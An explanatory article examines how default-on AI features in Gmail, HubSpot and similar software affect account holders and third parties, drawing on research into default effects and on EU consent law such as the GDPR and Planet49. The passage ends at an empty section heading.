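# How embedded AI features should signal their presence when users never opted in

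## AI features that arrive switched on, and the people they affect

An embedded AI feature is a function built into software that people already use for something else, such as an email program, a word processor, or a customer relationship management (CRM) system, which stores a company's contacts, messages and sales records. The function usually relies on a language model running in the background. Many of these features are default-on, meaning that they work from the start unless someone switches them off. Unlike someone who opens a chatbot knowing that it is AI, a person whose inbox starts producing summaries did not choose to use AI. That person has to work out from settings, notices and labels what the software reads and what it does with that information.

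Gmail users were badly confused about this in the autumn of 2025. On 19 November, the technology YouTuber Dave Jones warned on X that Gmail had "automatically OPTED IN" its users to let it read all their private messages and attachments "to train AI models", as quoted in Tech Edition's *Google disputes claims that Gmail data is being used to train AI*. Jones told people to turn off "smart features", Google's name for functions that draw on message content, in two places. The marketing news site PPC Land reported that the post reached 7.9 million views, with 147,000 reposts within a day.

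At about the same time, a proposed class action in California alleged that Google had let Gemini, its AI model and assistant, track private communications by default since 10 October. According to the National Law Review, the complaint also objected that the setting's wording still implied the user had chosen it: "When you turn this setting on, you agree". Many people who passed the warning along probably confused the lawsuit's allegation that Gemini was reading communications by default with Jones's allegation about training.

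Google replied on 21 November that it had not changed anyone's settings, that smart features had existed for many years, and that it did not use Gmail content to train Gemini. 9to5Google's *Google says Gemini isn't trained on Gmail, pushing back on 'misleading reports'* describes the statement as fairly direct, though Google's use of the word "misleading" left open the possibility of other concerns.

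The next day the security company Malwarebytes corrected its article repeating the warning, *Gmail can read your emails and attachments to power "smart features"* (2025). The settings were old, the corrected version explained, but Google had recently reworded them and made them more prominent, which led many readers, including Malwarebytes, to suspect a new policy. Gmail does scan messages to filter spam, sort mail and suggest text, but that is not the same as training Google's generative models. The correction was less clear about whether users had ever agreed to the settings. Google maintained that they were opt-in, while users reported different experiences. Google's help page lists only certain regions where the settings are off by default. The corrected article also kept its old instructions, including a warning that "AI training may continue" if the reader missed a switch.

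The training claim therefore looks wrong, although the correction rests on Google's documentation and other reporting, not a technical test. The complaint that the features were switched on without giving users a clear choice is better supported.

### Running a feature, improving it and training a model

Running a feature that summarises messages requires processing each message, and the summary goes back to the person whose mailbox it is. Improving the feature means the vendor, the company that supplies the software, learns from people's content or behaviour to make the same function work better for everybody. Training a general model means using the data to adjust a model that serves many products, so traces of the data could in principle affect answers given to strangers.

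Google's *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet* states that Gemini uses a person's content to give more useful responses. It also states that Google does not train the underlying generative models on data from Workspace, its suite of office applications, without permission. According to the page, Google uses interactions, such as accepting or rejecting a spelling suggestion, to make improvements, but anonymises or aggregates them first.

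Google goes further in the explanation for European users on its smart features help page. It reserves the right to process their "Workspace Content & Activity", including the content of emails and documents, to improve any smart feature they have turned on. One example is Smart Compose, which suggests text as a person writes an email and which Google developed using aggregated Gmail data. What Google learns this way may persist after the person turns the setting off or deletes the content. The November denial concerned Gemini, so none of this contradicts it, but a user who concluded from it that Google learns nothing from their mail would be mistaken.

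The same Google setting controls both running AI features and improving them. HubSpot, a CRM vendor, has a separate switch for training, called "AI Model Training", which is on by default. According to HubSpot's *Manage AI settings*, the AI features keep working when a customer turns it off. HubSpot's published policy is thus close to what Jones alleged about Gmail, except that HubSpot trains its own models on the data. The switch also covers more than its name suggests, since a company has to turn it off to stop HubSpot from using its data to help determine email deliverability.

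The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, also treats using an AI tool and allowing training on one's work as separate decisions. Its *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026) points out that people may object to such training whether they like an AI feature or find it a nuisance.

Users can also move data across these lines without quite meaning to. Someone with a personal Google account may connect Gmail to Google Search or the Gemini app so that a search for restaurants takes account of a hotel booking. The other service's terms then apply instead of Google's Workspace commitments, and those terms may allow training. Sood (2026) reports in *Google makes a privacy policy exception* that Google still does not use Gmail content to personalise ads by default, but its policy now makes an exception for content that users connect to services with personalised advertising.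 A person who connects Gmail to get better restaurant suggestions may not want it used for ads.

### What the features do in email, documents and CRM

Thread summaries are the clearest email example, partly because the way they start has changed. Gmail users at first had to ask for a summary, but Google later made Gmail generate them automatically for longer threads, as Chrome Unboxed described. On 10 November 2026, Google extended summaries and a drafting tool called Help me write to all Workspace users aged 18 and over, with both "ON by default" (Google, 2026).

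When a Gmail account holder opens a long thread, Gemini summarises the messages and replies in a card headed "AI Overview" above the first message. If the thread mentions a task with a due date, the card can offer a reminder, according to Google's *Catch up on email threads with AI Overview conversation summaries*. The account holder can minimise the card or mark it as a bad suggestion, but only after Gemini has processed the thread. In *How to turn off Gemini in Gmail*, Ellis (2026) describes expecting to ignore Gemini and then finding that the summaries appeared anyway.

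A suggested reply draws on the same messages, but somebody else may receive the resulting text. The software reads the conversation and offers a few short answers, which the account holder can use, edit or ignore. Help me write produces a full draft from an instruction, such as a request for a follow-up after an interview. How much it reads depends on the version. The one that Google extended in November 2026 is not personalised, but Android Authority's *Google opens its smartest Gmail writing feature to basically everyone* (2026) describes an upgraded version that picks up a user's style from emails they have sent. A question to the whole inbox can draw on even more mail. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Brings Gemini AI Features to Gmail* gives the example of asking who quoted for plumbing last year, which Gemini answers by searching old mail.

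In a document, AI works much closer to the writer's own sentences. An inline suggestion is text that AI proposes at the cursor while a person writes. The software sends the preceding words to a model and displays the predicted continuation in faint type. The writer presses one key to accept it or keeps typing to dismiss it. For a rewrite, the writer selects a paragraph, asks for something shorter or more formal, and compares the new version with the old. In both cases, the accepted words usually look like the rest of the text a moment later. The software may also send the vendor a record of what the writer accepted or refused, as part of its telemetry (data about how people use the software).

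AI features in documents and email often share controls. Hawkins (2026), in *Gmail's AI Summaries Highlight A Growing Problem With Google's Gemini Expansion*, complains that a person who wants Gemini in Docs and Sheets has to take it in Gmail too. According to Google's instructions, turning off smart features to remove thread summaries also disables AI writing and proofreading tools across Workspace.

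CRM features differ in that their output often goes into a shared record that colleagues then rely on. HubSpot's May 2026 documentation gives these default settings.

| HubSpot setting | What it allows | Starting state |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI tools and features | Staff can generate text and media; all other generative AI features depend on it | On |
| CRM data | AI can use customer records | On |
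| Customer conversation data | AI can summarise and respond to emails, call transcripts and other conversations | On |
| Files data | AI can use public files and files stored in the account | Off |
| Breeze Assistant | Staff can use HubSpot's AI assistant | On |
| AI model training | HubSpot may train its own models on the account's customer data | On |

Only a "Super Admin", HubSpot's highest level of user, can change any of them. HubSpot excludes from training any account that stores what it classes as sensitive data, and these accounts cannot opt in.

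HubSpot's *Use conversational enrichment for emails* describes a feature, in public beta as of September 2026, that reads one-to-one sales emails and replies to marketing emails. It extracts job titles, phone numbers and addresses from signatures or passing remarks and automatically updates the contact's record. It can also create records for people who are only mentioned in a thread, and detect that a contact is leaving their job or when they will be back in the office. Any colleague with access to the record can see the result. HubSpot doesn't say whether enrichment is on by default, but the general AI setting it requires is.

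Microsoft's *Turn on Copilot AI features* describes a milder design in its sales software, where an AI-written email summary enters the CRM only if the seller who views it chooses to save it. Features from Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, start on for some new customers and off for others, depending on location. Dynamics 365 Sales also shows an AI summary banner by default at the top of lead, opportunity and account records. Lead scoring, another common CRM function, scores a contact by comparing their details and recent activity with those of earlier customers. Sales staff use the score, which the contact never sees, to decide whom to call first.

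### Five parties to one email thread

Suppose Maria sells packaging for a firm that uses Gmail. Tom, a customer, writes that his colleague Lena is off sick until March and asks Maria to send the revised quote to him instead. After a dozen messages about box sizes, Gmail puts a summary above the thread, including a line about Lena's sick leave. Maria uses "Help me write" to draft a reply, glances over it and sends it.

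Google, the vendor, turned both features on by default. The administrator, who sets software options for everyone in Maria's firm, could have disabled Gemini in Gmail with a single control but left it on. Maria, the account holder, sees the summary and can turn the features off for herself, but Ellis found that switching off smart features in Gmail also removes the inbox tabs that separate promotions from personal mail.

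Lena is a third party, someone whose data the feature handles but who is not its user. Gemini has processed a fact about her health, and Gmail does not notify her. Tom is a third party too, because the software read his messages. He is also the recipient, the person who gets a message that AI helped to produce, and he cannot tell from the text that it did. One setting has affected all five people, and neither Lena nor Tom can change it or see that it is on.

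The effects last longer when a CRM is attached. If Maria's firm ran HubSpot's enrichment on its sales mail, the feature could copy the return date from Lena's out-of-office message into a record that the whole sales team can open.

Personal accounts have no administrator, but in a company the administrator's role complicates the terms "opt-in" and "opt-out". An opt-in feature stays off until someone agrees to it, and an opt-out feature stays on until someone refuses it, but that person may be the administrator rather than the user. HubSpot's generative AI, for example, is opt-out for the Super Admin, while an ordinary salesperson at the same company has no switch. If an administrator turns on a feature that the vendor shipped switched off, the company has opted in, yet for every employee the feature is on by default. A vendor may therefore call a feature "opt-in" when the person using it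 never had that choice.

### Permission, notice and effect

An AI indicator is any icon, label, message or log entry that shows a person that AI is acting or has acted. The "AI Overview" heading on a Gmail summary is one. The Gemini icon is a less informative one. Ellis found that it stays in the inbox after the user turns smart features off, and returns an error when someone tries to use it. Such an icon shows that a product contains AI, but not whether the AI has read anything.

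Indicators affect whether people notice a feature, which is easy to confuse with whether anyone permitted it. A feature was permitted if someone entitled to agree to it did so in the way the law or the contract requires. It was noticed if the person affected knew what was happening. Its consequences are a separate matter and might include a different sentence in an email, a new phone number in a record, or a thread that nobody read in full.

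Maria's summary card gives at least Maria good notice, since she can hardly miss it. Its visibility doesn't show whether she now reads threads less carefully. HubSpot's enrichment can have a clear effect but give poor notice. The record has plainly changed, and a Super Admin may have approved the enrichment, but the salesperson who opens the record may think a colleague typed the new job title.

In much of the Gmail dispute, people were answering different questions. Google was addressing permission when it said it had changed nobody's settings. Malwarebytes was addressing notice when it explained that old settings looked new after Google reworded them. Effect came up in the lawsuit. According to the litigator Vivian Wen, a federal court found in July 2026 that the plaintiffs had described what Gemini could access but had not identified anything it had actually accessed or used.

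## Choosing whether a feature starts on, off or with a question

In July 2026, Meta launched Muse Image, an image generator that could use photos from any public Instagram account unless the owner had opted out. A user only had to @-mention an account to base an image on it, according to *Meta shuts down AI tool after backlash over public Instagram accounts* (Miller, 2026). Instagram users shared instructions for opting out, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged its members to change their settings. Meta withdrew the feature within a week. According to *Amid criticism, Meta reins in new AI tool* (Veiga, 2026), the company said it had intended to give people control over their public content but had "missed the mark".

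People had a control, so they disagreed largely about its default setting. Here & Now's *Opt in or opt out?* (2026), a public radio segment from 22 July, raised the broader question of whether users should have to turn AI features off or vendors should wait for users to turn them on.

### Why people leave a default alone

Turning off a feature that starts on takes effort. According to Google's instructions, a Gmail user who wants to turn off Gemini's summaries on a computer has to open the full settings page, scroll to "Google Workspace smart features", open a further menu, change the switch and save. The steps are easy, but the user has to know that the switch exists and work out what else it controls.

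People also take a default as advice. If a mail provider or an employer has turned a feature on, users may reasonably assume that somebody competent checked it. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) calls this endorsement, and cites an experiment in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had set them. The paper also describes an endowment effect, in which people treat the preselected option as something they already have, so giving it up feels like a loss.

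Another factor is inattention, which Goldin and Reck model in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2018) by dividing people into active choosers, who compare both options, and passive choosers, who consider only the default. Time pressure seems to matter here. In four experiments for *The Limits of Defaults* (2021), one of them on a nationally representative sample, White and colleagues found that defaults had more influence when people had to decide quickly, and little or none when they had longer. Someone clearing an inbox before a meeting is probably closer to the hurried group.

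A vendor has more reason to treat inaction as agreement under some of these explanations than others. A user who keeps a feature because they trust the vendor has made a decision of sorts, while one who never noticed it has not. The vendor cannot tell the two apart from usage figures alone.

### How large the effect is

The main meta-analysis of default experiments, by Jachimowicz and colleagues, pooled 58 comparisons between opt-in and opt-out versions of the same choice, with 73,675 participants. The opt-out version raised uptake by an average of 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations, depending on the statistical model. In the 38 comparisons with a yes-or-no outcome, the average gap was about 27 percentage points. With a gap of that size, if 40% of people accepted something under opt-in, 67% would accept it under opt-out.

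The results varied widely. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 found a statistically significant effect in the expected direction, ten found no clear effect, and two found an effect in the opposite direction. Defaults had larger effects on consumer choices and smaller ones on environmental choices. They also worked better when trained raters judged that the design made the default look like a recommendation or the status quo.

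The raters' scores for ease did not predict the size of the effect, but the experiments hardly varied how difficult it was to refuse. Jachimowicz and colleagues contrast them with Chile, which went from letting people refuse organ donation with a tick box to requiring a notarised statement. In software, the switch may be beside the feature or several menus away, so a product team shouldn't conclude from this result that making it hard to find is harmless.

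A later dispute raised doubts about the whole field of nudging, which tries to influence choices without forbidding options or changing incentives much. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues combined 447 estimates of the effects of nudges and reported an average of 0.43 standard deviations. Two groups replied that publication bias had inflated this figure, because studies that find an effect are published more often than studies that find none. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) gives a corrected average of 0.04. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) reports averages between −0.01 and 0.08 from three correction methods.

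However, the collection mixed defaults with reminders, information labels and larger portions of pasta. For the category that includes defaults, Maier and colleagues reduced the average effect from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43, and called the evidence inconclusive. Szaszi and colleagues warned against expecting large and consistent effects, but made an exception for defaults.

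Government trials had similar results. DellaVigna and Linos (2020), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained the results of all the trials run by two American "nudge units", including unpublished ones. In the 126 trials they analysed, nudges raised uptake by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. In the 2022 published version, they attributed about 70% of the difference to selective publication. Their main analysis left out default changes, which the units had tried in only one trial, and they noted that such changes tend to have larger effects.

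In *Meaningless Means #1*, Joe Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn (2022) reject the average itself, arguing that a mean across such different interventions does not describe any of them. They also suspect that publication bias may understate the effect of defaults rather than exaggerate it, since researchers have little reason to publish an effect that everyone already expects. Jachimowicz and colleagues ran a bias check that fits this suspicion, as it suggested that the missing studies had found larger effects. When they added estimates for those studies, the average rose to 0.80, but they advised caution because the results varied so much.

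Replication Index's September 2026 reanalysis, *What is the Effect of Nudging?*, attributes the near-zero averages to an assumption that the true effects form a symmetrical bell curve. Fitting that curve requires inferring many negative results that nobody published. Even in the critics' own models, nudges that work in the intended direction have an average effect of 0.26 or 0.44. These figures again cover nudges of every kind, so they do not establish how large the effect of defaults is.

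There is still good evidence that defaults often have a large effect, and the dispute over nudges hardly weakens it. But the 27-point average is a poor forecast for any particular AI feature. It comes from a review whose literature search ended in May 2017, long before Gmail had Gemini, and the review itself recommends testing each application.

### Four ways to start

When a feature is on by default, users find out about it by seeing its output, if any is visible. Gmail's thread summaries are on by default in most of the world.

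A vendor can also start with the feature on and show a message that explains what the feature does and lets users turn it off. If the message appears beside the first summary, the software has already processed a thread before the user sees the notice. The feature also stays on for everyone who closes the message unread, so the default keeps most of its influence.

A forced choice at first use has no default. The first time the feature would be useful, the user has to answer yes or no before going on. According to an older Google help page for administrators, *Turn on or off Gmail, Chat, and Meet smart features and personalization*, Gmail did something similar, asking users to choose in a pop-up window if their administrator had not set a value. The weakness is that people may click whatever closes the window. Jachimowicz and colleagues left forced-choice comparisons out of their meta-analysis,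 so their 27-point gap can't be used to predict how people would answer.

A feature that is off by default does nothing until the user turns it on, but it can still be visible. For example, when Gmail users still had to ask for a summary, the feature could be in plain view without reading a thread unprompted.

Vendors can also set different defaults for different customers. In April 2024 the blogging service Micro.blog introduced a single switch for all its AI functions, as its developer explained in *New AI global setting* (Reece, 2024). The switch started on for anyone who joined from that day and off for existing customers, unless they had already used an AI feature such as podcast transcripts. This was sensible for existing customers, because most had signed up for a service without the new features and those already using transcripts would have been annoyed to lose them. It is less clear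 whether new customers knew what they were getting. The stakes were lower than in email, since Reece said there were no plans to use AI on anything except public data.

### The argument over starting on

Vendors argue for turning features on by default partly because most people do not explore settings menus. If a useful feature is off by default, many people who would like it will never find it, and research on defaults supports this. Someone who struggles with long messages in a second language might benefit from summaries every day but never think to look for them.

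Vendors can also point out that users never opted in to spam filtering or the red line under a misspelt word, and most would complain if either disappeared. The boundary between such conveniences and "AI" is blurry. According to Google's administrator documentation, the Gmail setting that controls suggested text also controls the sorting of mail into tabs and the cards that track parcels.

A visible button lets users discover a feature and start it with one click. This works well for one feature but less well for twenty, because the buttons become clutter. Summaries and drafting tools also differ from spam filters in ways that weaken the comparison. A spam filter moves unwanted mail into a folder the user can check, and people expect a mail service to do that. A summary takes the place of reading what a colleague wrote, and a drafting tool produces words that go out under the user's name.

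The main argument against turning a feature on by default is that leaving it on doesn't show that people want it. If nearly everyone keeps the feature, they may like it, or they may not know it is there. Vendors can fairly reply that the same problem applies when a feature starts off, because not turning on summaries isn't the same as rejecting them. Supporters of opt-in can't dismiss high retention as inertia while treating low uptake as proof that nobody wanted the feature.

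The choice of default has to depend on how much harm a wrong guess does and to whom. If the vendor wrongly starts a feature off, the user misses a convenience but can turn it on later. If the vendor wrongly starts it on, the user has to notice, find the switch and perhaps give up something else, as Gmail users do when they lose their inbox tabs. By then the software has already processed their messages, and whatever Google has learned from them to improve its features may persist. The vendor gains users when it wrongly starts a feature on, which is a reason not to rely on its judgement alone. In Meta's case, much of the harm fell on people who had never used the tool.

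### When an administrator chooses

In a company, the administrator may be better placed than the vendor or the employee to choose whether a feature starts on, off or with a question. Administrators can read the contract, test the feature and find out whether staff handle medical or legal correspondence. Asking every employee to do this would be wasteful, and a firm may have good reasons to forbid a feature altogether.

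The case for letting an administrator turn a feature on for everyone is weaker, because the feature uses employees' messages and employees have to deal with a bad summary. An employer's default probably also seems more like an endorsement than a vendor's does, since staff may think their manager expects them to use the feature. An administrator who never opens the AI page in the control panel passes the vendor's default on to the whole firm.

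Google partly addresses this problem by letting administrators either set a default that users can override or leave the decision to each user. HubSpot gives ordinary salespeople no way to override their administrator's choice. Administrators can reasonably turn a feature off for everyone, since doing so exposes nobody's messages to it. If they turn it on, employees should still be able to refuse it, at least where it reads their correspondence or writes for them.

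### The same features with different defaults

Google's smart features are off by default for users in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Japan, and on by default everywhere else.

The difference comes at least partly from law, not from the sensitivity of the mail, which is no greater in Munich than in Chicago. For users in the EEA, the UK and Switzerland, Google names consent as its legal basis for running these features, though whether turning on a switch amounts to valid consent is a separate legal question. Google doesn't mention Japan in its explanation of its legal bases.

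The regional split may explain some of the disagreement in November 2025 over whether Gmail's settings were opt-in. According to Google's documentation, they are opt-in for users in Paris but not in Toronto.

Google's page for users goes by where a person lives, while its page for administrators goes by where the organisation's domain is based. It is unclear which applies to the work account of someone who lives in London and works for a firm based in Chicago.

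Google's European settings show that a large email service can operate with these features off by default. But the Gmail setting bundles old and new features together, so a European user who leaves it off also goes without sorted tabs. Separate switches would let Google keep the older features on by default and the newer ones off, and would make it easier to tell which ones people want.

### What switching rates can reveal

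Google presumably knows how many people have these settings on in each region. Those figures give only a range, often a wide one, for how many people want the features.

In a hypothetical test, a vendor randomly assigns users to two versions of a summary feature. When the feature is off by default, 12% turn it on, and when it is on by default, 4% turn it off and 96% keep it. The 12% presumably want the feature, since they went out of their way to get it, and the 4% presumably don't. The remaining 84% would keep whichever default they were given, which is compatible with either preference. The share of users who want the feature could therefore be anywhere from 12%, if none of the 84% want it, to 96%, if all of them do.

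*12% ≤ share of users who want the feature ≤ 96%*

A vendor could quote the top of that range as satisfaction, and a critic could quote the bottom as rejection, from the same experiment. Goldin and Reck set out the assumptions that a calculation of this kind needs, and each could fail for an AI feature:

- The default changes what people choose but not what they want. This fails if people come to like summaries by having them for a month.
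- The two groups are alike apart from the default. Random assignment takes care of this, but a comparison of Europe with the United States would not, because the users also differ in language, law and attitudes to privacy.
- Anyone who would make the same choice under either default really prefers that option. This fails if people misunderstand the switch, or turn it on only to get their inbox tabs.
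- The default pulls everyone in the same direction, if it pulls them at all. This fails if some people reject whatever a company has preselected but would have turned the same feature on themselves.

The last assumption matters even if few people are contrary. With these numbers, up to 4% of users could be contrary, which would widen the range to between 8% and 100%.

A vendor might also look only at the people who would resist a default. Under the four assumptions, they make up 16% of users, and 75% of them want the feature. This doesn't establish that 75% of all users want it, because people who act on settings may differ from people who don't. When Goldin and Reck examined enrolment in company pension plans, the employees whom the default swayed were more likely to want a pension than those who would have made the same choice regardless. With AI summaries, the difference could go in either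 direction.

The range narrows when fewer people follow the default. In Goldin and Reck's hypothetical example, 40% of customers let a company use their data for advertising under opt-in and 65% do under opt-out, so between 40% and 65% want to allow it. The 84-point gap in the invented summary test is about three times the average in the meta-analysis because it is meant to represent a switch that few people ever visit, where usage figures are the weakest evidence of what users want.

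### A rule for choosing

People's behaviour under a default can't prove what they want, so a product team needs other grounds for choosing the starting state. The most important are how sensitive the data is, how easily the user can undo the result, whether the feature affects other people, and whether users of that kind of software already expect it.

A feature should start on only if all four factors are favourable. It should start off if it can affect other people in ways the user can't undo. Otherwise, the software should ask at first use and do nothing until the person answers. The rule doesn't simply add up the advantages, because usefulness to the account holder shouldn't cancel out harm to someone else. This is a judgement about who should bear the harm from a wrong guess, and experiments with default settings can't prove it right.

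| | Spelling correction | Thread summaries | Automatic sending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of data | Low if the text stays on the device | High: private mail, including other people's | High: may disclose anything in the mailbox |
| Reversibility | The writer can ignore or undo a correction | The user can close the card but not undo the processing | None once somebody has read the message |
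| Effects on others | Slight | Usually slight, but worse if the summary is wrong and the user acts on it | Direct |
| User expectations | Long established | Divided | Few people expect it |
| Starting state | On | A question at first use | Off |

Spelling correction should not always start on. If the software sends a draft contract to the vendor's servers and the vendor keeps the text, the data is no longer low in sensitivity, and the vendor should ask the user about that separately. A tool that silently replaces words also deserves more caution than one that underlines them, because it can change an unusual surname without the user noticing.

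Thread summaries are the hardest of the three. A vendor can argue that the account holder already has every message in the thread, so a summary reveals nothing new to anyone. If the vendor processes the thread only to produce the summary, keeps nothing afterwards and provides a switch that controls nothing else, it is defensible to have summaries on by default, with clear notice. Gmail's summaries do not meet those conditions, because their setting also controls other features and allows Google to use content to improve them. Gmail could instead ask when a user first opens a long thread and can see what a summary would be for.

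Automatic sending should stay off even when a user has agreed to AI features in general, because letting a feature suggest replies doesn't give it permission to send them. People already accept out-of-office replies, which go out without anyone checking each one, but the account holder writes the text and turns them on.

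## Checking what the law requires towards the account holder

In the European Union, a company needs a legal ground before its software processes anyone's personal data. A product team may therefore be unable to ship an email summariser in Germany with the feature on by default, even if the team considers it harmless. American law mostly applies later, once a company has broken a promise or somebody can show harm.

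The team should first ask whether the feature processes personal data, and on what legal ground. It can then check whether the rules on confidential communications require consent regardless of that ground, whether the vendor must disclose the AI, and whether turning the feature on breaks an earlier promise. These checks concern the account holder, but correspondents have their own rights, some of them under wiretap law, and the account holder's agreement does not always cover them.

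### Personal data and the need for a legal ground

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Nearly every email qualifies. Processing means almost any operation on the data, including automated reading, so summarizing an email counts even if no employee sees the message and the software discards the summary a second later. Vendors based outside the EU have to comply if they offer services to people in the EU. The most likely exception is a feature that runs entirely on the user's device and sends nothing back, because the vendor then never holds the data.

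The controller, the party that decides why and how to process the data, needs the legal ground. For a personal mailbox, the controller is the vendor. For a work mailbox, it is normally the employer, and the vendor is a processor acting on the employer's instructions. But if the vendor also learns from the mail to improve its product for other customers, it is pursuing its own purpose and normally needs its own legal ground. Running a feature, improving it and training a model therefore raise separate legal questions, even if one switch controls all three.

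Article 6 of the GDPR lists six legal grounds for processing personal data. Three of them could plausibly cover an AI feature in a mailbox: the user's consent, the need to perform a contract with the user, and the vendor's legitimate interests.

### What counts as consent

Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous.

Consent is freely given only if the person can refuse or withdraw it without being worse off. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, explained in its 2020 guidelines on consent that a vendor can support a claim that consent was freely given by showing that withdrawal doesn't make the service worse. Google would have trouble showing this for Gmail, because users who withdraw consent lose the sorted inbox tabs.

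Specific consent relates to a particular purpose, so a user should be able to accept summaries while refusing to let the vendor learn from their mail. Informed consent requires the user to know at least who is processing the data, why, and that they can withdraw consent. Unambiguous consent requires a statement or a clear affirmative action, and the GDPR's preamble rules out "silence, pre-ticked boxes or inactivity".

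The vendor must also be able to prove that the user consented, and must make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. If a user can accept summaries with one click in a pop-up but has to go through a settings page, another menu and a save button to stop them, the vendor probably fails the second requirement.

The leading case on consent by inaction concerned an online prize draw that the German company Planet49 ran in 2013. The entry page had two boxes. Entrants had to tick the first, which allowed sponsors to contact them. The second was already ticked, and allowed an advertising service to track their browsing with cookies, small files stored on their devices. Entrants could untick it and still take part. A federation of German consumer organisations sued, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice whether leaving the box ticked amounted to consent.

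In October 2019, the Court of Justice held that leaving a pre-ticked box ticked did not count as consent. People who leave the box ticked may agree, but they may also not have read the text beside it or even noticed the box, and nobody can establish objectively whether they agreed. Pressing the button to enter the draw didn't count either, because consent has to relate specifically to the data processing in question.

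Usage figures leave the same doubt. In the hypothetical summary test, for example, 84% of users would have kept whichever setting they were given. A product manager may still read high retention as weak evidence of approval, but after *Planet49* a vendor can't treat it as consent.

A switch that is off by default, like Google's in Europe, avoids this problem. But Google's switch bundles several features and purposes, so a regulator could reasonably doubt that someone who turned it on only for the sorted tabs has given specific consent to the rest.

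### Contract and legitimate interests

*Planet49* does not outlaw every feature that starts on. It binds vendors that rely on consent, and a vendor may claim another ground.

A vendor could argue that it must process users' messages to provide the mail service with AI summaries that it promised them. The Court of Justice read this contract ground narrowly in 2023, in a case between Meta and Germany's competition authority. The processing must be "objectively indispensable" to something integral to the contract, so it isn't enough that the terms mention it or that users find it handy. People managed email for decades without summaries, so the ground is weak for a summariser added to an existing mailbox. It is much stronger for an app sold to summarise mail, or when a user presses a "Summarise" button.

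Legitimate interests is a more flexible legal basis. The vendor must identify a lawful interest, show that the processing is necessary for it, and weigh it against users' interests, including their reasonable expectations. Users have a right to object. In a December 2024 opinion on AI models, the EDPB accepted that this basis can cover developing and deploying AI, giving the example of a conversational agent that assists users. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused, in urgent proceedings, to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults who had not objected. An opt-out design can therefore be lawful in Germany.

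Processing private mail is harder to justify than processing public posts, because people expect their mail to stay private. The vendor would also have to explain why a button that summarises a thread on request isn't enough. If the button serves the same interest with less processing, automatically summarising every long thread is hard to call necessary.

The rules are stricter for sensitive data. Article 9 prohibits processing information about health, religion, political opinions and similar matters unless an exception applies, and neither a contract nor legitimate interests is an exception. In the Meta case, the Court held that the prohibition covers a whole set of data collected together if it contains even one sensitive item that can't be separated from the rest. On a strict reading, a single email from a clinic would bring a summariser under Article 9, and the obvious exception to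 rely on is explicit consent. Vendors can reply that this reading would also apply to ordinary spam filtering, which Europeans have relied on for decades. The Meta case was about tracking people across websites and apps, so it doesn't settle how Article 9 applies to mailboxes.

Whatever the legal ground for processing, Article 25 requires data protection by default. Unless the user chooses otherwise, the controller may process only the personal data that each specific purpose requires. This limits how much data it collects, how far it processes the data, how long it keeps it and who can see it. The vendor has to be able to justify the default for each purpose separately, though Article 25 doesn't require every optional feature to be off by default. A vendor that prepares and stores summaries of threads nobody has opened would struggle to justify that default.

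### Confidential messages and the user's device

The ePrivacy Directive, an older EU law that member states have written into their own legislation, adds two rules that still apply when there is a legal ground under the GDPR.

One rule in the ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of communications. It prohibits anyone other than the users from intercepting, storing or otherwise monitoring messages without those users' consent, unless the law authorises it. For years it was unclear whether this rule covered webmail, and in June 2019 the Court of Justice held that Gmail was not an electronic communications service under the rules of the time. A new EU telecoms code widened the definition of such services from December 2020, which brought webmail under the directive.

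It is less clear whether the rule still protects a message after it has arrived. The directive's preamble treats an email's transmission as complete once the addressee collects it from the server, so a vendor could argue that a summary made afterwards is not interception. But in 2021 EU lawmakers passed a temporary exemption so that mail and messaging providers could keep scanning for child sexual abuse material. They evidently thought scanning private messages without consent would otherwise be unlawful, even for a purpose few people oppose.

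The other rule, which Planet49 broke with its cookies, requires a company to get consent before storing information on a person's device or reading what is already there, whether or not the information is personal data. An exception covers what is strictly necessary to provide a service that the user has explicitly requested. A default-on feature is hard to fit into that exception because the user did not request it.

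The device rule probably matters more for writing aids than for summaries. A summariser can work on mail already on the vendor's servers, without reading anything stored on the user's phone. An inline suggestion tool that reads an unsent draft on a laptop and sends it to a model is much closer to what the rule covers.

### Why an employee's agreement is weak

The EDPB's guidelines call it problematic for employers to rely on consent, such as asking staff to click "I agree", because employees are unlikely to feel free to refuse. An employee may worry about seeming uncooperative, even if the company has no intention of punishing anyone. Consent can still work where refusal has no consequences, such as for an optional writing aid when managers can't see who uses it.

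For most workplace features, the employer therefore needs a legal ground other than consent, usually its legitimate interests, and must carry out the balancing test itself. When an administrator accepts the vendor's terms, the company enters a contract, but the people whose mail the software reads have not consented. In Germany, the works council, elected by staff to represent them, also has a say over technical systems capable of monitoring employees' behaviour or performance. These could easily include an AI feature that logs who accepted which suggestion.

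### What the digital omnibus changed

The EU's "digital omnibus" has changed vendors' duties to account holders less than its name suggests. One part, the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), it amends the AI Act and two other regulations, on aviation and machinery. The GDPR is not on that list. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a wider legal basis under the GDPR among the main changes, but only for some processing meant to detect bias. That could help a vendor test whether its model treats groups of people differently, but not justify reading mail to summarise it.

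In November 2025, the European Commission proposed its main changes to the GDPR in a bill separate from the AI omnibus. The bill would state that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, except where other laws require consent, and that people have a right to object. This would strengthen the case for opt-out features, but the vendor would still have to pass the balancing test. The AI omnibus enacted none of these changes, and a team can't base a launch on them while they are only proposed.

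### Whether the vendor must disclose the AI

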